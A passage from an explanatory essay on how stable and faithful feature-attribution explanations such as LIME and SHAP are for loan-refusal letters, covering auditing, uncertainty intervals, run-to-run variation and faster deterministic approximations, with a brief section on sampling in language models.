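Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg strengthen the objection by considering an auditor who sees a random collection of decisions and explanations but cannot query the model. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the region where it should hold. The number of cases required grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest such region, and this share can be tiny. In an artificial example with $d$ features, any linear explanation either fails on at least a sixth of its region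 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Their analysis excludes Shapley-based methods, but for the methods it covers, applicants who pooled their letters often could not tell whether the explanations were invented.

Making the explanations reproducible wouldn't help those applicants, because invented explanations can be perfectly reproducible too. An auditor with access to the model would help, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this the only way forward. She can take Alice's application, change the feature named in the letter and see what happens to the score, without waiting for a similar applicant to turn up.

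She also needs to know what the letter is supposed to claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a definite verdict is possible once someone specifies the claim, the relevant comparisons and how to combine the results. For a loan refusal, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval standard, since the letter should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it.

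Their example of a credit model shows why the specification matters. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
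| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter based on exact Shapley values would name missed payments and inquiries on every run. The letter is true if it is read as saying that these factors have the largest shares of the total, but false if it is read as saying that correcting them would help most. An applicant whose utilisation was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it. A regulator who wanted letters to name the factors whose correction would help most could require that no unnamed factor lower the score by more than a named one, and the auditor could test this with four queries.

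Testing one factor at a time isn't always enough. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither factor matters. The auditor would also have to change factors in pairs, but ten factors make only 45 pairs.

So a regulator can enforce a particular claim about the model's behaviour, with a stated margin of error, even though no test measures faithfulness in general. Limits on vehicle emissions work similarly. The lender has to keep the letter and the model that refused Alice, but its explanation software doesn't have to give the same result twice. The check cannot establish that the explanation describes the model's internal steps, but Alice probably doesn't need to know those, though an engineer may.

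For decisions based on tabular data, Rudin suggests a rule that does not require measuring faithfulness. Organisations could not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require them to report the accuracy of readable alternatives, so that a regulator could judge whether the black box was justified.

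## The case for reporting the variation instead of removing it

Under both views so far, Alice gets a single list of reasons. A third view is that the lender can partly avoid choosing between reproducibility and faithfulness by reporting how uncertain the list is. If one run puts savings above credit history and the next reverses them, the lender can tell her that the two counted about equally. That statement may hold on every run, and it is more accurate than either ranking. Similarly, two opinion polls rarely give a candidate exactly the same share of the vote, but both can show that the race is too close to call.

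### Intervals around attributions

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which add a range to each attribution from LIME and Kernel SHAP. BayesLIME fits a linear model to random variations of the input, as LIME does, but it treats the original model's output $y$ for each variation as

$$y=\phi^\top z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

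where $z$ is the variation, $\phi$ holds the attributions and $\epsilon$ is the part of the output that the linear model misses. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variations close to the original, so the method allows for less error there.

Bayes' rule turns the recorded outputs into a probability distribution for each attribution. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains the attribution with 95% probability, if the assumptions hold. The centre of the distribution is the number that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have produced, so the interval adds information without changing the explanation.

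In one example, Slack and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years. With 100 variations, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, they were narrow enough to show that the defendant's sex mattered most.

A user can also choose the precision first and work out how many variations it requires. The software makes a small pilot run of $S$ variations, which gives the average squared error $s^2$ of the linear model and the average weight $\bar\pi$. The number of further variations needed is about

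$$\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, though in their derivation it is the distance from the estimate to either end. Suppose a pilot run of 200 gives $s^2=0.05$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. A margin of 0.05 on either side would take about 415 more variations, and a margin of 0.025 about 2,260 more, because halving the margin quadruples the total.

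The number needed varies widely between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest precision tested and from 200 to 20,000 at higher precisions. A lender that used the same number for everyone would therefore give some applicants much less reliable reasons than others.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 variations and counting how often they contained the value that the same method gave with 10,000. On a German credit dataset, the 95% intervals contained it 96.9% of the time for BayesLIME and 89.6% for BayesSHAP. The BayesSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow on this dataset, at least with so few variations.

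### Testing whether a feature matters

Someone who only wants to know which features were important may not need an interval for each. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which works with any attribution method and sorts features into important, unimportant and undecided.

By default, MeTFA makes ten copies of the input, adds small random noise to each, and explains each copy, so every feature gets ten scores. A clustering algorithm finds the threshold that best divides all the scores into high and low groups. MeTFA then counts how many of each feature's ten scores lie above it.

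If the feature's median score were exactly at the threshold, each score would be equally likely to fall above or below it, like a coin toss. At least nine of ten scores would then fall above the threshold with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, and at least eight with probability 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a feature therefore counts as important if at least nine scores are above the threshold, unimportant if at most one is, and undecided if two to eight are. The calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it works with as few as ten scores.

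MeTFA adds noise to the input, so it measures robustness as well as stability between runs. For Alice, it would explain ten slightly different versions of her application. To test only the variation between runs, a lender could instead run a sampling-based method ten times on her unchanged application and apply the same coin-toss calculation.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed explanation by averaging the scores near the median, which removes the variation instead of reporting it. For RISE, a sampling-based method for images, smoothing cut the average standard deviation under noise from about 0.116 to about 0.051. On the original images, a combined deletion-and-insertion score for faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE and from 0.466 to 0.433 for ScoreCAM, a method based on the network's activations. It rose from 0.236 to 0.277 for a third method, IGOS. On noisy images,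 the score rose for all three methods. Gan, Ji and colleagues suggest that the original explanations may have included fragile features that the model uses only on the exact image. If so, smoothing hides features that belong in a faithful account of that one decision.

### A refusal letter with a tie

Suppose a lender's software gives these attributions for a refusal, with 95% intervals. The figures are invented:

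| Feature | Attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 0.31 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Savings | 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| Credit history | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Checking account | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 |

The letter could read: "The main reason was the length of the loan. Your savings and your credit history came next, and counted about equally." This letter would stay the same if another run gave savings 0.19 and credit history 0.21, even though a ranked list would change.

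Overlapping intervals are only a rough sign of a tie. Two attributions of 0.25 and 0.20, each with a margin of 0.03, have overlapping intervals. But if their errors are independent, the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}$, or about 0.042, so the gap of 0.05 is probably real. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives another reason to look at the difference between two features instead of their separate intervals. It studies uncertainty in the values that a decision tree assigns to its leaves. The top of one feature's interval and the bottom of another's may come from different sets of leaf values, in which case they could never occur together. The paper recommends computing the difference between two features under the same leaf values, and grouping features into tiers when a full ranking would not be reliable. For sampling error, the software can similarly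 compute the difference between savings and credit history within each run and measure how much it varies across runs.

In the letter, savings and credit history differ by 0.01 with a margin of about 0.04, so they remain tied. More sampling might separate them, so a lender could create ties by sampling too little. To prevent this, someone should decide beforehand what difference is worth reporting, and the software should keep sampling until the margin is smaller than that. Any remaining tie would then mean that the two attributions are close.

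Even the verdict "tied" is not perfectly reproducible. When the true gap is about as large as the margin, roughly half of all runs will report a tie. The lender still needs to keep the seed so that an auditor can regenerate the letter, but fewer letters will depend on the seed.

The letter above contains no numbers, so Alice can get a reason without having to interpret an interval, and the lender can keep the intervals on file for an auditor. It's unclear whether "about equally" would help her or just make her trust the letter less. Slack and colleagues ran a study with 31 people but did not show them any intervals. Participants tried to identify handwritten digits after the researchers had hidden the parts that each method ranked as most important. They got 30.7% wrong when the hidden parts were chosen using BayesLIME and 25.7% wrong when they were chosen using LIME, which suggests that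 the uncertainty estimates helped pick better explanations. Slack and colleagues leave for future work whether such estimates would help people decide how far to trust an explanation.

A lender that must name the principal reasons may also worry that reporting a tie fails to do so. If the letter lists both tied features, Alice still learns what they are and loses only their order, which the software could not establish anyway. The problem arises when the letter has room for three reasons and the third ties with the fourth. The lender could then draw more samples, add a fourth reason if the rules allow it, or apply a tie-breaking rule that it published in advance, such as naming the feature that applicants can change more easily. Picking whichever feature ranked higher in the latest run would look more definite but would be no better supported.

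### What the interval leaves out

The most serious weakness is that an interval covers only sampling error. If a method gave the same wrong number every time, an interval based on repeated runs would have zero width. In the test of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the "true" values came from the same methods with more samples, so the results show that the intervals predicted where each method would settle, but not whether that answer is faithful.

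Slack and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the uncertainty in the error term, $\epsilon$. As the number of variations grows, the intervals around the attributions shrink to nothing, but the error term doesn't if the linear model fits badly. A narrow interval with a large error means that the software has found the best straight-line description very precisely, but the model isn't close to a straight line. An engineer could use that warning, though Alice probably couldn't. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still fail to capture a highly curved decision boundary and probably remains vulnerable to the same deliberate attacks as LIME and SHAP.

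Testing an explanation against the model as well can expose failures that an interval for run-to-run variation would not show. To measure a prediction's robustness to extra features, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with the features that an explanation selects, add a few others at random and record how often the model's prediction stays the same. About 150 random additions are enough to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however many features there are. In one photograph, the regions LIME selected were enough for an image classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more regions changed its answer to "coral reef".

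An interval also depends on what the software varied. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists several sources of variation in attributions, including the random perturbations, the background sample and the fitted model. An interval from BayesSHAP covers the perturbations but treats the background as fixed. If the lender also drew the background at random, it should redraw that too, or the interval will be too narrow. *RoSHAP* (2026) studies the whole distribution of attribution scores across samples and resamples of the data, which earlier work mostly summarised by averages or rankings. This distribution is more useful to a scientist than to Alice, because her lender used one particular model.

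### "Stochastic CHAOS" and language models

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, apply a similar argument to language models. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and greedy decoding shows only one. They argue that making models return the same text every time hides the models' uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare failures. They are arguing against the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which showed how to make a server return identical text for identical prompts and presented variation as a bug to fix.

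Joshi and colleagues distinguish *bitwise determinism*, where every run gives exactly the same text, from *distributional reproducibility*, where individual texts vary but their frequencies stay the same. A looser standard, *semantic stability*, requires only that the meaning stays the same. They accept that bitwise determinism is essential for debugging and regression testing and useful for some scientific audits, but they object to making it the default.

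Their experiments compare one greedy answer with several sampled ones. The table gives one model from each of three experiments:

| Task and model | Greedy | Several samples | How they combined the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy kept when questions are reworded or altered, GPT-4o | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.93 | Majority vote of 10 |
| Summaries that meet all instructions, LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% | Best of 8, chosen by a scoring rule |
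| Reasoning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Correct if any of 16 is correct |

In a fourth experiment, on recognising sentiment and sarcasm, most models were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate with greedy decoding than with a majority vote of 16 sampled answers. The researchers also argue that testing only greedy answers misses harmful ones that appear when users sample repeatedly.

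These numbers are weak evidence because it is unclear how many of them were measured. The values in the reasoning results are captioned "simulated", and a graph of accuracy on sentiment and sarcasm is labeled "Placeholder".

The comparison also confuses randomness with the benefit of having several attempts. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right about 73% of the time. A developer could make that vote deterministic by recording the nine seeds and running them on a server that controls rounding. The reasoning test especially favors sampling, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is correct. Tossing a coin 16 times would almost always pass the yes-or-no problems in the test.

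Most of these claims concern a model's outputs, such as whether it labels a sentence correctly or follows instructions, and only the reasoning experiment bears on explanations. Joshi and colleagues split each sampled chain of reasoning into steps and merged chains whose opening steps had similar meanings, which produced a branching map of the routes the model took. Greedy decoding follows one route, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill they report that, on average, only 38% of sampled chains followed that route at each step. They conclude that presenting a single chain as "the model's reasoning" is misleading, because the model's state is closer to a collection of plausible routes.

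That is a fair warning about how a model tends to reason, but it applies less well to a decision already made. If a language model refused Alice's loan after writing one chain of reasoning, other chains show what it might have written on another occasion, and some of them might have ended in approval. The experiment also checked the final answers and the consistency of the steps, but not whether any chain described the computation behind its answer.

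A lender could still apply the idea of distributional reproducibility to rationales. It could keep the refusal fixed, ask the model to explain it 100 times, and report that 70 of the rationales cited Alice's savings. The 95% margin of error on that share would be about nine percentage points, so a second batch would probably give a similar figure. Alice would learn more from this than from one rationale, because she would know that 30 didn't mention her savings. But the figure describes what the model writes about its decision, and all 100 rationales could leave out the feature that caused the refusal.

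## How much feature attributions change between runs

Alice's two lists have no reasons in common, but most explanations change less than that between runs, and some don't change at all. How much an explanation changes depends largely on the random choice of LIME's variations of the input, Kernel SHAP's groups of features, and the background rows.

### Where the randomness enters

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIME handles tabular data. LIME estimates the mean and spread of each feature in the dataset, then draws new points from normal distributions that match them, treating the features as independent. Because the points land all over the range of the data, LIME has to weight them by their closeness to the applicant. Before fitting the linear model, it keeps only a small number of features that help to predict the outputs.

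Small differences between samples can change a LIME explanation substantially. If the weights fall quickly with distance, the linear model depends mostly on a few points, however many LIME draws. When LIME keeps a fixed number of features, one that falls just below the cutoff disappears from the explanation. The problem is worse with many features, because the distances between points become nearly equal and the weights no longer separate near points from far ones. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, almost all the features in the explanation looked about equally important, and a new sample can easily reorder such a list.

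Kernel SHAP also fits a weighted linear model, but it generates its data by switching groups of features on and off. With $M$ features in total, a group of $s$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With 15 features, a group of one feature gets about 1,700 times as much weight as a group of seven, so the program starts with the smallest and largest groups. In the earlier case with a limit of 1,200 groups, the 240 it always includes carry about half of the total weight, and randomly drawn groups represent the other half. Kelodjou and colleagues believe this random draw is the main reason Kernel SHAP's explanations change between runs.

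The background rows add variation even if the program uses every group. For a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose Alice has €2,000 in savings, and applicants average €10,000 with a standard deviation of €15,000. The average of 100 randomly drawn rows will typically differ from the true average by about €1,500. Since Alice is €8,000 below the true average, her attribution for savings will typically be off by about 19%. With 1,600 rows, the error would be a quarter of that.

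### Early measurements

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four neural networks that detect malware or find flaws in source code. They ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured what share of the top ten features two runs had in common. They used the top 50 for the network that reads Android bytecode, which has far more features.

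| Method | Android apps | PDF files | Android bytecode | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| LEMNA | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.416 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 | 0.440 |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LEMNA is a method related to LIME and designed for security, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the output back through the network's layers. LRP and the two gradient methods use no random numbers, so their perfect scores follow from their design. For the other three methods, the average overlap in top features between runs never reached half.

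By chance alone, two lists of ten features would score 0.2 on the source-code network, which reads 50 tokens at a time, because they would share two features on average. The chance score on the PDF network, which uses 135 features, is about 0.07. The sampling-based methods scored much higher than that. On bytecode, two Kernel SHAP lists of 50 shared an average of only a third of one feature, but some of the apps had more than 500,000 features, and LIME and LEMNA ranked them from 500 variations. The bytecode result is therefore a poor guide to how much explanations would vary for a loan application with 16 features.

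In the same study, repeatability was a poor guide to accuracy. Warnecke and colleagues deleted each explanation's top features step by step and averaged the score the network gave its original answer, so a lower number means a better explanation. On source code, LIME scored best of the six methods, at 0.571, although its lists shared fewer than half of their features between runs. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients both repeated perfectly, but scored 0.856 and 0.574 respectively. Across all four networks, Integrated Gradients and LRP were the most accurate, while LIME was slightly ahead of plain gradients.

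Visani and colleagues wanted lenders to be able to check LIME's stability themselves, so they proposed two indices. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether repeated runs select the same features. If $F_a$ is the set of $p$ features that run $a$ selects, then for $m$ runs

$$\text{VSI}=\frac{100}{m(m-1)/2}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature gets similar coefficients across runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, counts how many pairs of runs have overlapping intervals for that feature, and averages the result over features. Both indices run from 0 to 100.

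Visani and colleagues had LIME select 7 of 20 features, so random selection would already give a VSI of 35. The CSI has a more serious weakness, which is that it can be close to 100 even when the coefficients vary a great deal, as long as their intervals are wide too. If the intervals correctly describe the sampling noise, two of them will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, however wide they are.

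They tested the indices on records of 56,311 borrowers from several Italian financial institutions, using a model made of many small decision trees, and ran LIME ten times per borrower examined. For one customer whom the model correctly rated a good payer, one choice of settings gave consistent explanations, in which the main reasons were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. When they changed how quickly the weights fall off and how strongly the linear model shrinks its coefficients, the runs gave quite different explanations. LIME's stability therefore depends a lot on its settings.

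In a similar test of Kernel SHAP, Kelodjou and colleagues explained one prediction from a dataset of dry beans 20 times, with a limit of 200 groups, and reported a Jaccard overlap of 0.74. Their formula divides the number of features found in all 20 lists by the number found in at least one. But each list had four features, so the formula cannot give a value between 0.6 and 1. The 0.74 is therefore probably an average over pairs of runs. If no two runs differed by more than one feature, about a third of the pairs would have had identical lists.

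The low limit helps explain the result. The dataset has 16 features, so the program could include all 32 groups with only one feature present or only one absent, but it had to draw the other 168 groups from more than 65,000. The limit usually recommended for 16 features is about 2,080. Kelodjou and colleagues also tested eight datasets with limits from 10 to 2,000, mainly to compare Kernel SHAP with ST-SHAP, their own more stable version.

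### When the model or the prompts change too

The methods that scored 1.0 in the security study give the same attributions only as long as the network stays the same. Gan and colleagues included all three when they tested methods on models fitted to 100 random splits of the data. They ranked each model's features by adding up the attributions for everyone in the training set, then compared rankings by the average share of features in common among the top one, top two and so on. On a dataset of DNA measurements, the highest-scoring method, at above 0.9, shuffles each feature's values and records how much worse a random forest predicts. Every other method scored below 0.3, including those that use no random numbers. Simple models such as linear regression did not always produce steadier rankings than complicated ones.

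Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar problem. They look for a *circuit*, the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour such as choosing "is" after "The book on the table" and "are" after "The books on the table". To find it, they replace the signal on each internal connection with the one from the other sentence and measure how much the output changes. They average these effects over many sentence pairs and keep the most important connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeated this procedure on 100 resampled datasets. In the three small language models it tested, the circuits changed substantially with the data, the wording of the prompts and the settings. Much of the instability arises because a connection's exact effect differs widely from one sentence pair to the next, and fast approximations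 of that effect add more.

Some of this variation reflects what the model does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits separately for 1,000 sentences written to different templates. In the small language model GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, so a search that averages over both would mix two different mechanisms. They also developed a scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable as the earlier method's when they drew new sentences from one template, which suggests that part of the earlier variation came from the search. However, these studies concern a model's general behaviour, and a circuit averaged over thousands of sentences does not explain a single decision.

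### Separate seeds for the model and the explanation

Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for the model and the explanation to compare the effect of retraining with that of rerunning SHAP. They trained a model once and explained its predictions five times with different background rows, then fixed the explanation's seed and varied the model's. Five runs make ten pairs, and they compared the explanations in each pair for everyone in the test set.

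They used four public datasets and five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, a basic neural network, and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Kernel SHAP had 100 background rows, a number common in the software's tutorials, and could use up to 1,024 groups. Three of the datasets have at most ten features, so 1,024 groups cover every possibility, and differences between Kernel SHAP runs on one model should come from the background rows. German Credit, the source of Alice's example, has 16 features, so the groups also vary between runs. The seed that should have controlled the choice of groups did not work in that case, so a lender that recorded such a seed might be unable to regenerate its explanation.

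To judge the size of the differences, Hwang and colleagues compared them with two kinds of simulated noise. For rankings, they slightly shuffled one ordering of the features, so that an ordering with $n$ reversed pairs was $q^n$ times as likely as the original, with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. For the raw numbers, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, giving most of it to the top third. They counted how often real runs differed by more than the lowest average difference from each simulation.

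The two comparisons gave opposite impressions. Measured by the distance between the raw attributions, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Measured by the top three features, it was often substantial. The table shows the results for FT-Transformer, which had the highest figures:

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs above the top-three threshold |
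|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Hwang and colleagues call the apparent steadiness of the raw numbers an "illusion of stability". That is fair, since Alice receives the list and not the numbers, but the contrast between the two is also partly due to the thresholds. Two top-three lists can only have a Jaccard distance of 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the threshold for German Credit was 0.298, so a single changed feature was enough to exceed it. Two lists drawn at random from 16 features would be about 0.88 apart on average. The threshold for the raw numbers was far more lenient. On Give Me Some Credit it works out at about 0.125, while a single explanation was on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one computed with all the training data as background.

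The percentages in the table are therefore best read as how often two runs disagreed about at least one of the top three features. The simulated rankings hardly depend on the number of features, so this reading should hold for all four datasets. A rate of 28% or 49% is high for a list that a lender presents as *the* reasons for a decision, but it doesn't mean the lists were close to random.

The top-ranked feature was usually more stable. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution for a person ranked first in 96% to 97% of FT-Transformer's runs. On Give Me Some Credit it ranked first in only 70%, and the top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. Choosing background rows more carefully, with a method called CTE, reduced that figure to 32%. In another test, on heart patients with 278 features each, the top three features differed in about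 four out of five comparisons.

Using more background rows stabilized attributions less reliably than the savings example suggests. With 25 rows, even the raw attributions for FT-Transformer sometimes differed by more than the lenient threshold, in up to 32% of comparisons on ACS Income. With 100 or more rows, this almost never happened. Changes in the top three features were more persistent and did not become steadily less common as Hwang and colleagues increased the background to up to 1,600 rows.

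### How unusual Alice is

Alice is person 187 in the German Credit data. FT-Transformer gives her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and five runs of Kernel SHAP produced these results:

| Feature | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Amount of credit | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
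| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature was in Alice's top three in more than three of the five runs, and no two runs had the same top three. The median German Credit applicant's explanation was much steadier, with three features that each made the top three in at least four runs. Simulated noise varied at least as much as Alice's rankings only 0.2% of the time, compared with 68% for the median applicant's. Alice's case shows how bad the problem can get, and that a lender can't rule it out by looking at averages.

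A lender can't assume that an explanation is stable because the model is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%. Explanations of the confident predictions usually changed less than those of the uncertain ones, but for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they changed more. A likely reason is that Shapley values add up to the difference between a person's prediction and the background average. In that dataset, 6.7% of people had serious payment problems. If the average prediction is 7% and someone's prediction is 3%, the ten attributions add up to −0.04, and the gaps between them may be tiny.

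Retraining the model usually caused more disagreement than changing the explanation method's background rows on German Credit and Diabetes, but less on the larger datasets, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. Dataset size may explain the difference, because retrained models tend to be more alike when the training set is large, while the background stayed at 100 rows for every dataset. Four datasets are too few to establish that size is the cause, but if it is, a bank with millions of records might gain more from improving its explanation software than from stabilising its model.

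None of these studies examined letters that a lender had sent. The researchers trained their own models, and Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose SHAP software for all five types of model. A lender with a tree-based model might use a faster program designed for trees. Their averages also cover everyone in the test set, including the many people a lender would approve, who would never receive a list of reasons. There is far more risk to divide among the features when an applicant's predicted risk is 60% than when it is 3%, so the reasons for refusals may be steadier than the 49% suggests, though Alice's case shows that they aren't always. A lender could find out by repeating the experiment on the people it refused, with its own model and software. On Give Me Some Credit, one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single GPU, or roughly ten seconds per person.

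## Whether a more stable attribution has to be a less faithful one

A lender can use more computation to make Alice's list of reasons more stable without making it less accurate. Other remedies change what the software calculates, and those can reduce accuracy.

### Spending more computing time

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) points out that with too few samples, LIME can show a feature raising the prediction in one run and lowering it in the next.

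They also get better results from the same number of samples by calculating which positions would give the most precise slopes, instead of scattering LIME's variations at random. With one feature, the best choice is two points at equal distances on either side of the applicant. Repeating those points would add nothing, because the model always gives the same output for the same input, so they place the remaining points very close to those two. They tested this on a smooth one-feature curve, with ten points per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 inputs. At almost every input, their lines fitted the curve better on average than LIME's. This is an easy case, though, and points bunched in a few places could miss a sudden jump between them.

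For Shapley values, the lender may not need to sample groups of features. If the model consists of decision trees, a program called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly by working through the leaves of each tree instead of trying every group. For other models, the lender can try every group if there aren't too many features. Kelodjou and colleagues did this for the dry-bean dataset, which has 16 features, the same number as Alice's application. An exact explanation took between 0.8 and 7.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 groups. Seven seconds is surely fast enough for a refusal letter, but each extra feature doubles the work, so at the same rate 30 features would take between three and a half hours and a day and a half. The exact answer still depends on the background data, so to reproduce it the lender has to keep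 the same rows or use the whole training set.

For models with too many features, Kelodjou and colleagues developed ST-SHAP, which mostly replaces the random choice of groups with a fixed order. They sort the groups into layers. Layer 1 contains every group with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 every group with two present or two absent, and so on. In the earlier case with 15 features and a limit of 1,200 groups, Kernel SHAP draws 960 groups at random. ST-SHAP instead includes all 910 groups in layer 3 and draws only the remaining 50 at random, all from layer 4. If the lender lowers the limit to 1,150, ST-SHAP draws no groups at random.

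Across eight datasets, ST-SHAP selected the same features on all 20 runs whenever the limit exactly filled a layer. Fidelity was measured by comparing the fitted linear model's outputs with the original model's. ST-SHAP did about as well as Kernel SHAP and sometimes better, and Kelodjou and colleagues concluded that it achieves stability without harming fidelity.

That test is weaker than it sounds, because each linear model was scored on the same groups used to fit it. The scores also tended to fall as the limit rose, since a more varied collection of groups is harder to fit with a linear model. A lender that trusted the scores might conclude that looking at less of the model produces a better explanation.

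Kelodjou and colleagues also compared both methods with exact Shapley values, which is a better test, and found them usually about equally close. Kernel SHAP did worse with small limits on some datasets, while ST-SHAP ranked the features less accurately for a neural network trained on the dry beans data. So in these experiments the extra stability came with little or no loss of accuracy. That isn't guaranteed for other models, because with 15 features and a limit of 1,150, ST-SHAP leaves out more than 96% of the possible groups. If the model behaves unusually when about half the features are present, Kernel SHAP might detect it, but ST-SHAP can't.

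### Stopping at the first layer

Kelodjou and colleagues also propose using layer 1 alone. It needs only $2M$ groups for $M$ features, so it is very fast, and it gives the same answer every time. They derive a formula for that answer. As in the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the average output with the applicant's values for group $S$, and $N$ is the full set. For each feature, the method averages its effect when it joins first and its effect when it joins last:

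$$\tilde\phi_j=\frac{[v(\{j\})-v(\emptyset)]+[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})]}{2}.$$

These averages may not add up to the total change in output, so the method divides the difference equally among all the features:

$$\phi_j=\tilde\phi_j+\frac1M\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde\phi_i\Bigr).$$

The equal division can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect. Suppose a model has four features and outputs 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each of these three adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins last, so its average is 0.5. Feature 4 never changes the output, so its average is 0. The averages add up to 1.5, but the output rises by only 1. The method therefore subtracts 0.125 from each feature's average, which gives feature 4 a score of -0.125.

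| Feature | Exact Shapley value | First-layer value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.125 |

Every run gives these numbers, so the method is reproducible. But an applicant would wrongly conclude that feature 4 had counted in the opposite direction from the others.

This doesn't contradict what Kelodjou and colleagues prove. They show that the first-layer values have three properties in common with Shapley values:

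- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to the total change in output.
- **Symmetry.** Features with identical effects get identical attributions.
- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The numbers in the table satisfy the first two, since they add up to 1 and the first three are equal. But Shapley's theorem has a fourth condition, the *dummy* axiom, under which a feature that never changes the output gets zero. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, so any rule that has the first three properties and sometimes differs from it must break the dummy axiom in some cases. Kelodjou and colleagues don't claim the fourth property, but they say the method retains the "good properties" of SHAP values. The missing property may be the most important one for a letter that is supposed to tell Alice what mattered.

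The errors can also change how the features rank. Suppose feature 4 adds 0.4 to the output on its own, and the model is otherwise the same. The exact values are 0.333 for each of the first three features and 0.4 for feature 4, which ranks first. The first-layer values are 0.375 for each of the first three and 0.275 for feature 4, which ranks last.

The method is exact when features interact only in pairs or not at all. If their effects simply add up, each feature has the same effect whether it joins first or last. If two features have an effect only together, each adds nothing by joining first and the whole effect by joining last, and the average is half, which is the Shapley value. The method makes errors when three or more features interact, because it still gives each of them half when the correct share is a third or less. A lender can't tell from the explanation whether its model contains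 such interactions.

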